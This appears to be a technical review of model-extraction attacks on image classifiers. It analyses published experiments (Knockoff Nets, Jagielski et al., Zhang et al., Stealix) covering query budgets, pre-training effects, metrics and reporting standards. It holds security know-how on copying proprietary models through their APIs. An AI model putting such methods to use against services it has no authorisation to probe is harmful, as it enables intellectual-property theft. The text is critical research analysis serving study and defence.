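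If an ImageNet classifier also took 100 queries per training image, copying it would take about 120 million queries, which would cost about $60,000 at the minimum price Google charged in 2016. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks of this kind do not appear to be a practical threat to models for complex tasks.

That conclusion is plausible, but it extrapolates from small images. The ratio is based on the number of queries researchers chose to make, which may be more than the attack needed. Researchers have begun to test harder tasks, and the review's appendix includes data-free attacks on victims trained on TinyImageNet, CelebA (faces) and Food-101 (dishes). The Food-101 attack, by Hondru and Ionescu, generates its images with a diffusion model and is designed to need only a few queries. Data-free attacks may therefore need far fewer queries with a good image generator, although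 such a generator has usually been trained on real photographs.

The ratio of queries to training images is also a poor measure of how hard a victim is to copy. Atli and colleagues sent the same 100,000 photographs to each victim, which came to 1.2 queries per training image for the retina-scan classifier and 17 for the bird classifier, because the bird dataset is much smaller. The copy's accuracy was 6 points below the victim's on bird photographs and 18 points below on retina scans.

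Another option, which Oliynyk and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to divide the number of queries by the number of weights in the victim model. By this measure, the 20-million-query attack looks efficient. It used 0.95 queries for each of ResNet-34's 21 million weights, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed five per weight to extract their small neural network in 2016. Because an attack's apparent efficiency depends on the denominator, a report should always include the absolute number of queries.

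### How many results are comparable

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that two attacks are, in principle, comparable only if both attackers have the same knowledge. They distinguish four kinds of images (original, problem-domain, unrelated and generated), three forms of answer (labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients) and two options for the copy's architecture (the victim's or a different one). This gives 24 combinations, and a paper with several experiments can fall under more than one.

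In the most studied combination, the attacker sends unrelated images, receives only hard labels and uses a different architecture from the victim's. This combination has at most 11 papers, less than a quarter of the total, and two of them may not belong there because they don't make the victim's architecture clear. Of the 24 combinations, a quarter have no papers, a third have at most one, and more than half have at most three. No paper tested an attacker who receives explanations for problem-domain or unrelated images. Problem-domain images are the least studied of the four kinds, although Oliynyk and colleagues consider them perhaps the most practical choice for an attacker.

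Two data-free attacks in the 2023 survey are hard to compare because the attackers received different information from the victim. Both used 20 million queries, a ResNet-34 victim with 95.5% accuracy and a ResNet-18 copy. The copy by Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy, and the copy by Miura and colleagues reached 92.3%. But Miura and colleagues had adapted the earlier attack to a victim that also returns explanations of its answers, so the 4.2-point difference does not show that their method would be better against a victim that returns only probabilities.

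The rule is too strict when an attacker with less information produces a better copy of the same victim. That comparison is still useful, because the disadvantage makes the result more impressive. The rule can also be too lenient, since papers under the same combination may use different datasets, victims or budgets, and one copy may be pre-trained while another is not.

Most of the papers don't report whether their models were pre-trained. Only 7 of the 47 report whether the victim started from random or pre-trained weights. One used random weights, three used pre-trained weights and three tried both. For the copy, 18 papers report this, of which nine used random weights, seven used pre-trained weights and two tried both. If the review had also separated pre-trained copies from the rest, there would have been 48 combinations, and the 29 papers that don't report the copy's starting weights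 could not have been assigned to any of them with certainty.

Papers also report different scores, which makes comparison harder still. No score appears in all 47 papers, so two attacks tested under the same conditions may have no score in common. Even papers that both report transferability may measure it differently. Oliynyk and colleagues list 12 papers that report it, with maximum changes per pixel from 0.01 to 0.90. The 0.25 they list for Juuti and colleagues matches that paper's limit of 64 out of 255 brightness steps. On that scale, 0.01 is less than three steps and 0.90 is about 230. A limit of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture uniform grey, so success at that level may not mean that the copy revealed a weakness specific to the victim.

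Five of the 12 papers used the same iterative method, projected gradient descent, with a limit of 0.03, and all five included CIFAR-10 among their datasets. But two trained their copies on generated images and three on real ones, so their scores don't show which attack is better.

### Ambiguous data categories

Attacks are hard to sort by the attacker's images because researchers use the same terms for different things. Suppose a researcher trains a victim on half of CIFAR-10's training images and gives the attacker the other half. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues define original data as the images that actually trained the victim, which would make the attacker's half problem-domain data. In the 2025 review, they call the attacker's half original data because it comes from the same distribution as the victim's. Other researchers are similarly divided.

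The broader definition groups attackers with quite different advantages. A neural network usually classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so an attacker who sends those images gets back nearly the same labels people gave them. An attacker who sends images from the same dataset that the victim wasn't trained on also receives some of the victim's mistakes.

The boundary between problem-domain and unrelated data is also unclear. Sets of general photographs often include some of the victim's classes by accident. Some researchers remove these images, while others keep them and report the size of the overlap. Oliynyk and colleagues classify both kinds of query set as unrelated because, in every paper they reviewed, more than half of the images are unrelated. An attack in this category may therefore have used many relevant images.

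"Data-free" can mean that the attacker uses no real images at any stage, or only that the copy doesn't train on any. *ES Attack* meets the stricter definition because it starts from random noise. Other attacks meet only the looser one because they use an image generator trained on real photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues adopt the looser definition but point out that an attacker who needs photographs to train a generator needs the same data as one who sends the photographs directly to the service.

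The 2025 review doesn't seem to apply its looser definition of "data-free" consistently. According to the 2023 survey, an attack called GAME uses real images to train a generator, then trains the copy on the generator's output. GAME should therefore count as data-free under the looser definition, but the review lists it under problem-domain and unrelated data.

### A reporting checklist

The review also makes recommendations for designing and testing attacks. Rearranged as a checklist for reporting an experiment, the main ones are:

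- **The attacker's images.** Name the source and category, and check for overlap with the victim's training and test images. Consider removing shared images if the attacker is not supposed to have them.
- **The victim.** Give its dataset, architecture and accuracy, and say whether it was pre-trained and on what. For a comparison with an earlier attack, use the same victim or train a new one to about the same accuracy.
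- **The copy.** Give its architecture and any pre-training. If the attacker is not supposed to know the victim's architecture, the copy should have a different one.
- **Other models.** Describe any image generator or other auxiliary model and the data that trained it.
- **The answers.** State whether the victim returns labels, probabilities or explanations.
- **The queries.** Give both the budget and the number the attack used. Ideally, include queries spent on labelling a validation set, which the attacker uses to monitor or adjust the copy's training.
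- **The scores.** Report accuracy and fidelity on the dataset's full, unmodified test set. For transferability, follow established methods from research on adversarial images.
- **Comparisons.** Test earlier attacks that assume the same knowledge, and repeat the new attack without each of its added components to see which ones help.
- **Reproducibility.** Publish the code with instructions, and report negative results too.

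Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend tests against defences and on live services.

Many of these items require no new experiments. In each of the 40 papers that don't say whether the victim was pre-trained, one sentence would have been enough. Some query counts are also missing. The 2023 survey gives none for *ES Attack*, so it could not calculate the attack's efficiency.

The checklist itself omits repeated runs and margins of error, which readers need to tell whether a two-point improvement is more than chance. It also omits how accurate the copy would have been without the victim's answers. This matters most for pre-trained copies, which may owe much of their accuracy to earlier training.

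### Limits of the review

In the review, Oliynyk and colleagues do not explain how they searched for papers, so readers cannot judge how complete the set of 47 is. They were more explicit about selection in their 2023 survey, where they included papers that propose or compare attacks and defences, and excluded near-duplicates and papers that only apply an existing attack.

Some details in the review are wrong or incomplete. According to the text, 13 papers use GTSRB, but the appendix lists only 12. The missing paper is probably the one by Atli and colleagues, who attacked a traffic-sign classifier that the appendix omits. The appendix also omits the ImageNet classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked. The text says that nobody has used an EfficientNet as a copy, but the appendix lists one in a paper by Jindal and colleagues. The review mentions only FGSM for the transferability tests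 of Juuti and colleagues, who also used iterative methods.

These errors hardly affect the main findings. A recount of the appendix gives the same totals as the text for the other five common datasets, including 38 papers for CIFAR-10. But the errors could matter for small differences, such as whether two or three papers test a particular combination of conditions.

Inferring missing information can cause larger errors. In the 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that Atli and colleagues used 1.2 million queries per victim, about the size of the ImageNet training set. The actual number was 100,000, so the estimate makes the attack appear to need 12 times as many queries as it did. The 2025 review also relies on inference, but it says so and describes its solutions to the ambiguous cases as suggestions.

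Counting papers also gives a different impression from counting experiments. In one paper in the review, Yan and colleagues trained 16 victim architectures on each of four datasets. Those 64 victims are 27% of the 235 in the review's tally of architectures and datasets, but in the dataset counts the paper has no more weight than one with a single victim. The paper counts are better evidence of what researchers usually choose to test, while the victim tally is better evidence of how much each architecture has been tested.

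### Comparison with another 2025 survey

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, by Zhao and colleagues, covers attacks on language and graph models as well as image classifiers, including models that run in the cloud, on local devices and across networks of participants. Zhao and colleagues agree that evaluation methods vary considerably between types of attack, but they define the scores differently than the review of image classifiers does.

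The clearest conflict is over the definition of transferability. Zhao and colleagues define it as the copy's ability to perform well on related tasks or datasets, whereas Oliynyk and colleagues define it by whether adversarial images made to fool the copy also fool the victim. A copied dog classifier that adapts well to cats would have high transferability by the first definition, even if none of the adversarial images made for it fooled the victim.

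Zhao and colleagues also list "extraction accuracy" and fidelity as separate scores, but describe both as measures of how well the copy reproduces the victim's predictions on test data. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" as another name for fidelity. A reader who finds "transferability" or "extraction accuracy" in a paper therefore needs to check the formula before comparing the number with one from elsewhere.

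Zhao and colleagues call imitation attacks a systemic threat to machine-learning services, citing examples from language models, autonomous driving and finance. Oliynyk and colleagues are more cautious about the danger to image classifiers, and call for more experiments with small query budgets to find out how dangerous the attacks are in practice. The published experiments on image classifiers fit the more cautious view better, since they mostly use small pictures, older architectures and ten-class tasks.

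## Experiments on ImageNet and other large photographs

Researchers have also attacked classifiers of larger and more varied photographs, often with the help of ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes include individual dog breeds as well as household objects. An "ImageNet experiment" does not necessarily attack an ImageNet classifier, because the dataset can have three different roles in a test:

- **The victim's task.** The victim sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers score the copy on the same task.
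- **The query pool.** The attacker sends ImageNet photographs to a victim that may do something quite different, such as grading retina scans.
- **The source of pre-trained weights.** The copy, the victim or both start from a network that has already learned ImageNet's classes.

Orekondy and colleagues used the second and third roles in the Knockoff Nets experiments, while Jagielski and colleagues used the first and second. In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) repeated part of the Knockoff Nets work without pre-trained weights and then attacked an ImageNet classifier.

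| Experiment | Victim's task | Attacker's images | Copy's starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues | Four other datasets | ImageNet and other collections | ImageNet |
| Jagielski and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | No pre-training mentioned |
| Zhang and colleagues, Caltech-256 | Caltech-256 | Caltech-256 or ImageNet | ImageNet or random |
| Zhang and colleagues, ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet | Random |

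### How overlapping roles raise the score

A network trained on ImageNet already responds to shapes, textures and parts of objects. To copy a bird classifier, the attacker replaces the network's last layer, which chooses among ImageNet's classes, with a new layer for the victim's 200 species. The copy can't identify the species before the first query, but it has much less to learn than a network with random weights.

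The advantage may be larger if the victim also started from ImageNet weights, because victim and copy then begin as similar networks. If the attacker's queries also come from ImageNet, they resemble the photographs the victim was trained on before it was trained to classify birds. The victim's outputs are then probably more informative than they would be for unfamiliar images, although none of these experiments measures that effect separately.

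If ImageNet filled all three roles, the score would show very little. A copy that starts from ImageNet weights and keeps its last layer is already an ImageNet classifier before the attack, so it would have high relative accuracy even if the attacker sent no queries.

### The Knockoff Nets benchmark

Orekondy and colleagues attacked four victim models. One classified general objects (Caltech-256), another classified 200 bird species with about 30 training photographs each (CUB-200-2011), and a third classified 67 kinds of indoor scene, such as casinos and prison cells (Indoor67). The fourth graded diabetic eye disease in retina scans on a five-step scale. All four were ResNet-34 models that started from ImageNet weights and returned a probability for every class.

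In the main experiments, the copies were also ResNet-34 models with ImageNet weights. The attacker drew 60,000 photographs at random from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs. Orekondy and colleagues used a subset of OpenImages with about 550,000 images in 600 categories. For comparison, they trained copies on the victim's answers to its own training images. The table gives each copy's accuracy, with relative accuracy in brackets.

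| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Own training images | ImageNet queries | OpenImages queries | Victim's classes also in ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) | 42% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) | 1% |
| Indoor67 | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) | 15% |
| Retina scans | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) | 0% |

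The bird result is the most surprising because the copy identified 68.0% of the test birds, although only 2 of the 200 species have a matching ImageNet class. The test set has roughly the same number of photographs of each species, so those two species can account for only about one percentage point of that score. The copy must therefore have learned to identify most of the other species from photographs of other things.

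The copy could learn classes missing from its query set because the victim returned probabilities even for irrelevant photographs. The Caltech-256 victim gave one ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.77 for "floppy disk", although the query set contained no pictures of floppy disks. Such answers are wrong as labels, but they show which visual features the victim associates with a class. When the copy was later tested on three photographs of floppy disks from the test set, it classified two correctly.

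The overlap figures understate how relevant ImageNet is to the bird task, because Orekondy and colleagues counted a class only if ImageNet had the same class or a narrower one. The bird dataset's three hummingbird species, for example, do not count as matches because ImageNet has only a general "hummingbird" class. An attacker who sends ImageNet photographs to the bird classifier still sends some photographs of birds.

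The retina copy's relative accuracy of 0.82 is inflated by chance, because its test set had 200 scans for each of the five grades and guessing would be right 20% of the time. Subtracting that 20% from both models' accuracies lowers the ratio to (47.7 − 20)/(58.1 − 20), or 0.73, while the bird copy's ratio stays at 0.89 after the same kind of correction. The victim was also wrong on more than 40% of the retina scans, so even a perfect copy would have been a poor diagnostic tool.

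Relative accuracy differed by at most 0.04 between ImageNet and OpenImages, and Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large, diverse set of images makes a good query set. The results support using either collection, but they are weak evidence that any such set would work, because only two were tested, both consist of general photographs, and every copy started from ImageNet weights. The largest difference, 3.4 points on Indoor67, may be partly chance, because that test set has only about 1,300 photographs and each score has a margin of error of nearly ±3 points.

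### Choosing queries and limiting answers

Orekondy and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that learns which categories of photographs to send. It favours categories that the victim classifies with confidence, that produce varied answers or that reveal differences between victim and copy. With ImageNet photographs, the adaptive method raised accuracy by 0.8 points on Caltech-256, 1.7 on birds and 3.4 on indoor scenes, but lowered it by 3.1 on retina scans. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across all victims, but the retina results contradict this.

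In its best-known result, the adaptive method needed only 10,000 queries to copy the bird classifier as well as random selection did with 60,000. However, the image pool for that experiment combined ImageNet and OpenImages with the training images of all four victims, and the method learned early on to pick the victim's own training images. With OpenImages alone, it reached 57% accuracy on birds about 1.5 times as fast as random selection, which better indicates what an attacker without the victims' training images could gain.

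Restricting the victim's answers had a larger effect. When the Caltech-256 victim returned only a hard label, copies reached 76–84% of the accuracy they had with all 256 probabilities. They reached 91% of that accuracy with two probabilities and 96% with five. Rounding every probability to two decimal places lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

The copy's architecture also mattered. AlexNet, the simplest network tested, made the worst copies, while the largest networks, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161, made the best. All of these results came from pre-trained copies, and the pre-training turned out to be important.

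### Why later papers adopted the setup

Knockoff Nets offered tasks with up to 256 classes at a moderate cost. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* calls the attack easy to carry out and very effective, with far fewer queries than attacks that use generated images. The datasets are public, and an attacker who picks photographs at random needs no special method for making queries.

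*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) used three of the four datasets, with ImageNet photographs as queries and a pre-trained ResNet-34 as the copy. The ImageNet photographs helped significantly when the attacker knew little about the victim's data, especially on Indoor67 and Caltech-256. These two datasets share the most classes with ImageNet, but class overlap can't fully explain the result, because the original copies of the bird and indoor-scene classifiers had the same relative accuracy.

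*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) also used the bird dataset to test transferability. It compared a new attack with five earlier ones, including Knockoff Nets, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 10 of its 255 brightness steps. Adversarial images from the Knockoff Nets copy fooled the victim in 21–25% of cases if the copy had learned from hard labels, and in 35–38% if it had learned from probabilities. Under the same conditions, the success rates of the five earlier attacks differed by at most about five percentage points. Using probabilities instead of hard labels changed each attack's rate by more than that.

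Two papers that use Knockoff Nets may not have run the same attack. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* reports that the attack's adaptive version had no official implementation, so the researchers wrote their own and left out part of the original design. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, from 2026, uses an adaptive version from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, with a reward based only on differences between the victim and the copy.

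### Copying an ImageNet classifier

Jagielski and colleagues attacked a much stronger victim, a model with 193 million weights that had learned from a billion Instagram photographs the attacker couldn't obtain. It classified 84.2% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. The attacker had ImageNet's training photographs without their labels and sent the victim either 10% of them, about 130,000, or all 1.3 million.

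The copies learned from slightly flattened versions of the victim's probabilities. The training program raised each probability to the power 1/1.5 and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 became 0.81 and 0.19, which gave the less likely class more influence.

Jagielski and colleagues judged the copy by whether it beat a baseline, not by how closely it approached the victim. The baseline was a network with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs with ImageNet's own labels. If the victim's answers were no better than those labels, the attacker would have gained nothing from the victim's billion private photographs.

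The main results are in top-5 accuracy, on which the victim scored 97.2%:

| Copy's architecture | Share of images queried | Baseline with ImageNet's labels | Copy with victim's answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 0.85 points |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 1.31 points |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 0.55 points |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 0.56 points |

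The copy beat the baseline every time, so by the chosen definition the attack succeeded. The gain was smaller when the attacker queried all the images, but the baseline also had fewer mistakes left to correct. For the larger network, the copy trained on the victim's answers made about 8% fewer mistakes than the baseline when the attacker queried 10% of the images, and about 9% fewer when the attacker queried all of them. If the researchers tested on the usual 50,000 photographs, the gains are too large to be sampling error. They give only one result for each setting, though, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary between training runs.

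Relative accuracy would have made the attack look far more successful. The best copy's top-5 accuracy was 97% of the victim's, but the baseline reached 96% without using any of the victim's answers. Fidelity has the same problem, since the baseline's top-5 fidelity was 95.1%, compared with 96.2% for the copy.

Jagielski and colleagues rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the copy to recognise the rotation as well as the class. The rotation task needs no labels, so an attacker who queried only 10% of the photographs could still train the copy on the other 90%. The best copy trained this way reached 64.5% top-1 accuracy. A baseline trained with ImageNet's labels reached 62.5% with the rotation task and 61.2% without it. Using the victim's answers instead of ImageNet's labels therefore added 2.0 points, and the rotation task added 1.3 points to the baseline. The best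 copy was still almost 20 points less accurate than the victim.

Unusually, this attacker already had a large set of photographs that matched the test exactly. Jagielski and colleagues consider this natural for an attacker who has images and wants them labelled. The small gain over the baseline understates the benefit to such an attacker, whose realistic alternative is paying people to label the photographs. At the $1–2 per 1,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues give for commercial image services, having the service label all 1.3 million would cost $1,300–2,600. The experiment shows that a strong classifier can replace human annotators and do slightly better, but not that a copy inherits most of what the victim learned from its private data.

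### Removing the pre-trained weights

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what happens when no suitable pre-trained model is available, as might be the case for a company's specialised internal data. Their results need careful reading because the victim, the copy's architecture and the queries change from row to row:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy | Copy's starting weights | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
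|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | 78.4% | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | 78.1% |
| Same | 78.4% | ResNet-34 | Random | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | 20.1% |
| Same | 78.4% | ResNet-50 | Random | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | 21.1% |
| Same | 78.4% | ResNet-18 | Random | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | 21.8% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 | 85.2% | ResNet-18 | Random | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | 22.4% |
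| Same | 85.2% | ResNet-18 | Random | 100,000 from ImageNet | 29.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.5% | ResNet-18 | Random | 100,000 from ImageNet | 23.6% |
| Same | 84.5% | ResNet-50 | Random | 100,000 from ImageNet | 18.1% |
| Same | 84.5% | ResNet-50 | Random | 1,000,000 from ImageNet | 77.8% |

The first two rows differ only in the copy's starting weights. Accuracy falls from 78.1% to 20.1% when those weights are random, even though the attacker sent images from the victim's own dataset. Guessing among 256 classes would be right about 0.4% of the time, so the copy with random weights still learned something.

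Zhang and colleagues infer that shared ImageNet weights give the attacker prior knowledge of the victim itself, beyond a general ability to recognise images. They may be right, but the table can't separate the two explanations because it includes no copy pre-trained on a dataset that the victim had not used. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, likewise concludes from the re-examination by Atli and colleagues that Knockoff Nets works well across architectures, provided both models are pre-trained.

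The small number of images could also explain part of the fall. Ten thousand images are only about 39 per class, which is very few for training a ResNet from random weights with any kind of label. The table has no network trained from random weights on the same images with human labels, so it doesn't show whether the victim's answers were poor training labels or there were too few images.

The rise from 22.4% to 29.7% could be due to the tenfold increase in queries or to the different source of images, since both changed at once. With 100,000 queries on ImageNet, ResNet-18 did better than the larger ResNet-50, which suggests that the advantage of larger copies in the Knockoff Nets experiments depended on pre-training. The last two rows differ only in the number of queries, and accuracy rises from 18.1% to 77.8%. A copy therefore doesn't need pre-trained weights if the attacker has enough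 relevant photographs, though this one was trained with a million queries.

The ImageNet results have two further problems. First, the victim's accuracy of 84.5% is higher than that of the much larger model that Jagielski and colleagues attacked. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how a ResNet-50 reached it, so the relative accuracy of 0.92 for their best copy is doubtful. Second, they report the best test accuracy they observed for each copy, which makes the scores slightly optimistic.

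Zhang and colleagues' copies scored surprisingly low with 100,000 queries, at 18–24%. Jagielski and colleagues reached 61.2% with about 130,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and mention no pre-training. If their network started from random weights, the number of photographs can't explain most of the difference. Architecture and training settings probably can, as Zhang and colleagues used an unusual schedule with many passes through the data and little reduction in the learning rate. Their ImageNet scores may therefore depend as much on how they trained the copies as on how hard the victim was to imitate.

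### Reading newer ImageNet results

The ImageNet attacks by Jagielski and Zhang date from 2019 and 2021, so an attacker in 2026 may be able to exceed their scores. Jagielski and colleagues expected attacks to improve as methods for learning from unlabelled photographs matured. A newer score is comparable with theirs only if the victim model sorts images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the copy has not already learned those classes from ImageNet's labels.

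In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) list "ImageNet" as one of their training datasets, but a figure caption calls it ImageNet100, which usually means a subset of 100 classes. Their main victims are encoders, which turn a photograph into a list of numbers for other programs to use instead of assigning it a class. To measure accuracy, they add a classification layer to the victim and to the copy and train that layer on a separate task, such as CIFAR-10, so the resulting score is not the accuracy of a copied ImageNet classifier.

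## Experiments on EuroSAT, PASCAL VOC and DomainNet

Few attacks on image classifiers are tested on EuroSAT, PASCAL VOC or DomainNet, and none of the three is among the field's six most common datasets. Zhuang and colleagues used all three, along with CIFAR-10, to test an attack called Stealix. The earlier example of a satellite-image classifier with 98.2% accuracy and a copy with 65.9% comes from their tests. Suitable images are hard for an attacker to obtain for each of the three datasets, but for different reasons.

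### What each dataset tests

EuroSAT consists of 27,000 satellite images, each 64 × 64 pixels, in ten classes of land use. Helber, Bischke and colleagues (*EuroSAT*, 2017) cut them from Sentinel-2A pictures of 34 European countries. Each image shows a square 640 metres wide, at 10 metres per pixel. The classes are annual crop, permanent crop (such as vineyards), pasture, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highway, residential buildings, industrial buildings, river, and sea and lake.

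These names give little idea of what such places look like from orbit. Someone who asks an image generator for "a photo of a forest" will usually get trees seen from the ground. Classifying the images is fairly easy for anyone with a labelled set of satellite images. Helber and colleagues reached 98.57% accuracy with a pre-trained ResNet-50 and 88% with a two-layer network. The attacker's main difficulty is therefore finding or making the right pictures.

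Photographs in PASCAL VOC often show several objects, and Zhuang and colleagues labelled each photograph with the class of its largest object. An attacker with a single example of a class may not know which object in it determines the label. The relabelled dataset has 1,464 training images and 1,449 test images in 20 classes, or about 73 training images per class, which makes it by far the smallest of the four datasets.

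DomainNet shows the same 345 classes of common objects in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and drawings from the online game Quick, Draw! For *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) collected images in five of the styles through search engines. They hired 20 people to remove unsuitable results and kept 423,500 of 1.2 million images. They then added 500 game drawings per class, or 172,500 in all. These counts add up to 596,000, but the paper gives a total of 569,010. In research on imitation attacks, DomainNet can be used to test whether an example in one style is enough to copy the victim's behaviour in the other five.

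### The design of the Stealix experiment

Zhuang and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 victim on each dataset. Only the PASCAL VOC victim started from ImageNet weights. They trained the copy, a ResNet-18, with the same settings as the victim and did not tune it. They don't state the copy's starting weights.

The victim returned only hard labels. The attacker did not know the class names, the victim's architecture or its training data, but had one real image of each class (the seed image) and could send 500 generated images per class. This allowed 5,000 queries to a ten-class victim and 10,000 to the PASCAL VOC victim. The attacker trained the copy on the seed images and on the generated images, which were labelled with the victim's answers. Each score is the mean accuracy of three runs.

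The seed images give the attacker a small but important advantage. From them, the attacker learns how many classes there are and gets an example of each. In this experiment, the images come from the victim's own dataset. Zhuang and colleagues consider this realistic because the attacker would probably be a competitor with a little data of its own. In Oliynyk and colleagues' terms, the attack combines generated data with a very small amount of original data.

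Stealix makes its query images with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns a written prompt into a picture. A second public model, which compares pictures with text, helps find a prompt that matches the seed image. The attacker generates ten pictures from the prompt and sends them to the victim. The victim's answers show which features to keep and which to avoid, and the most successful examples guide the next round of prompts.

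In one case, the PASCAL VOC seed image for "person" also showed a prominent dog. The first prompt produced pictures of dogs, and the victim model classified none of them as "person". A later prompt avoided the features of those pictures, and the model classified all the new pictures as "person".

### Results on the four datasets

Zhuang and colleagues compared Stealix with five other ways of obtaining query images, and with an attacker who has the victim's training images:

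- **Victim's training images.** The attacker sends images that trained the victim. The paper calls this a reference upper bound.
- **Knockoff.** The attacker sends pictures from another public dataset, as in Knockoff Nets.
- **DFME.** This is the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues, which trains its own image generator. It had 2 million queries per class.
- **ASPKD.** This attack, by Hondru and Ionescu, generates 5,000 images per class, sends some of them to the victim and estimates labels for the rest.
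- **Real Guidance.** The attacker generates images from the seed image and the prompt "a photo of a", followed by the class name.
- **DA-Fusion.** The attacker learns a prompt from the seed image, without using the victim's answers to improve it.

| Source of query images | Seed image | Class names | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own accuracy | – | – | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
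| Victim's training images | – | – | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Knockoff | No | No | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME | No | No | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |
| ASPKD | No | Yes | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Real Guidance | Yes | Yes | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| DA-Fusion | Yes | No | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| Stealix | Yes | No | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

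Stealix made better copies than the five other attacks on every dataset. Its copies were 14.7 to 22.2 points more accurate than Real Guidance's, even though Real Guidance had the same seed images and also the class names.

The Stealix copies are much less accurate than their victims. On CIFAR-10, the copy misclassifies about half of the test images and the victim 6%. Stealix reached 49.6% accuracy there with 5,000 generated images, while Jagielski and colleagues reached 53.4% with ordinary training on a victim's answers to 250 real images. The comparison is rough because the networks and training settings differed, but it suggests that real images from the right source improve a copy far more per query.

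The row for the victim's training images allows a fairer comparison, because the copy model and its training settings are the same. On EuroSAT, CIFAR-10 and DomainNet, the Stealix copy reaches 65% to 69% of the accuracy of the copy trained on the victim's images, so the generated images work about equally well on all three datasets by this measure. The higher score on EuroSAT seems to reflect its classes being easier to learn, since the copy trained on the victim's images also did much better there than on the other two.

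Zhuang and colleagues do not report fidelity, the share of images on which the copy agrees with the victim. For PASCAL VOC, the two accuracies show only that it is between 22.7% and 57.3%.

Zhuang and colleagues report prompt consistency, the share of generated images that the victim assigns to the intended class. An attacker can calculate it without a labelled test set, but it is a poor guide to the copy's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, consistency was close to 100%, but the copy's accuracy was only 49.6%. A generator can score highly by repeatedly producing typical pictures of a class, and a copy trained on them may fail on unusual ones. The measure is more useful for comparing prompts within a dataset. With equal numbers of images, prompts with higher consistency gave better copies on all four datasets.

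Zhuang and colleagues also tested on EuroSAT whether a better description could replace the victim's feedback. They gave the seed image and class name to InstructBLIP, a model that writes text about images, and used its prompts to generate the queries. The copy reached 55.2%. For the residential class, the prompt was "an aerial view of a residential area", but the victim assigned only 8.8% of the resulting images to that class, compared with 71.0% for Stealix.

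Zhuang and colleagues treat InstructBLIP as a stand-in for a human attacker, but a person could look at the victim's answers and rewrite a poor prompt, which the experiment did not let InstructBLIP do. So the experiment is better evidence for the value of feedback than for the limits of human prompts.

Stealix also led on EuroSAT when the copy had a different architecture. It beat DA-Fusion by 14.6 points with a ResNet-34 copy but by only 3.3 points with a MobileNet, a small network for devices with limited computing power. Changing the victim's architecture had less effect, as the ResNet-18 copy had about 66% accuracy against three of the four victim architectures and 73.4% against the fourth, VGG16.

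DFME's copies probably learned nothing useful on EuroSAT, where all four copy architectures scored 11.1%. The largest EuroSAT classes each have 3,000 of the 27,000 images, or 11.1%, so a copy that assigned every image to one of those classes would get this score. The conditions were unusually hard for DFME, which reached 87.4% on CIFAR-10 when it received probabilities and could send unrounded pixel values.

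In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) describe a later attack that also generates its queries with Stable Diffusion. As in the Stealix experiment, the victim is a ResNet-34 that returns hard labels and the copy is a ResNet-18. They test the attack on SVHN, CIFAR-10, GTSRB, STL-10 (larger pictures of animals and vehicles) and CIFAR-100. Four of these five datasets are among the six most common ones.

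Thesia and Suthar's main result is 52.1% agreement with the victim on SVHN after 2,000 queries, which cannot be compared with a Stealix accuracy on another dataset. Even on CIFAR-10, which both papers use, the victims differ, because Thesia and Suthar started theirs from ImageNet weights. Their description also doesn't explain how the attack can choose images by how uncertain the victim's probabilities are when a hard label does not reveal this.

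### Why Stealix beat the "upper bound" on PASCAL VOC

On PASCAL VOC, the Stealix copy reached 40.0%, while the copy trained on the victim's own images reached 34.6%. This is surprising, because an attacker with the victim's training images should do at least as well as one who has to generate substitutes. Zhuang and colleagues explain that the attacker using the victim's images ran out of them. The victim's training set has only 1,464 images, while Stealix generated and sent 10,000.

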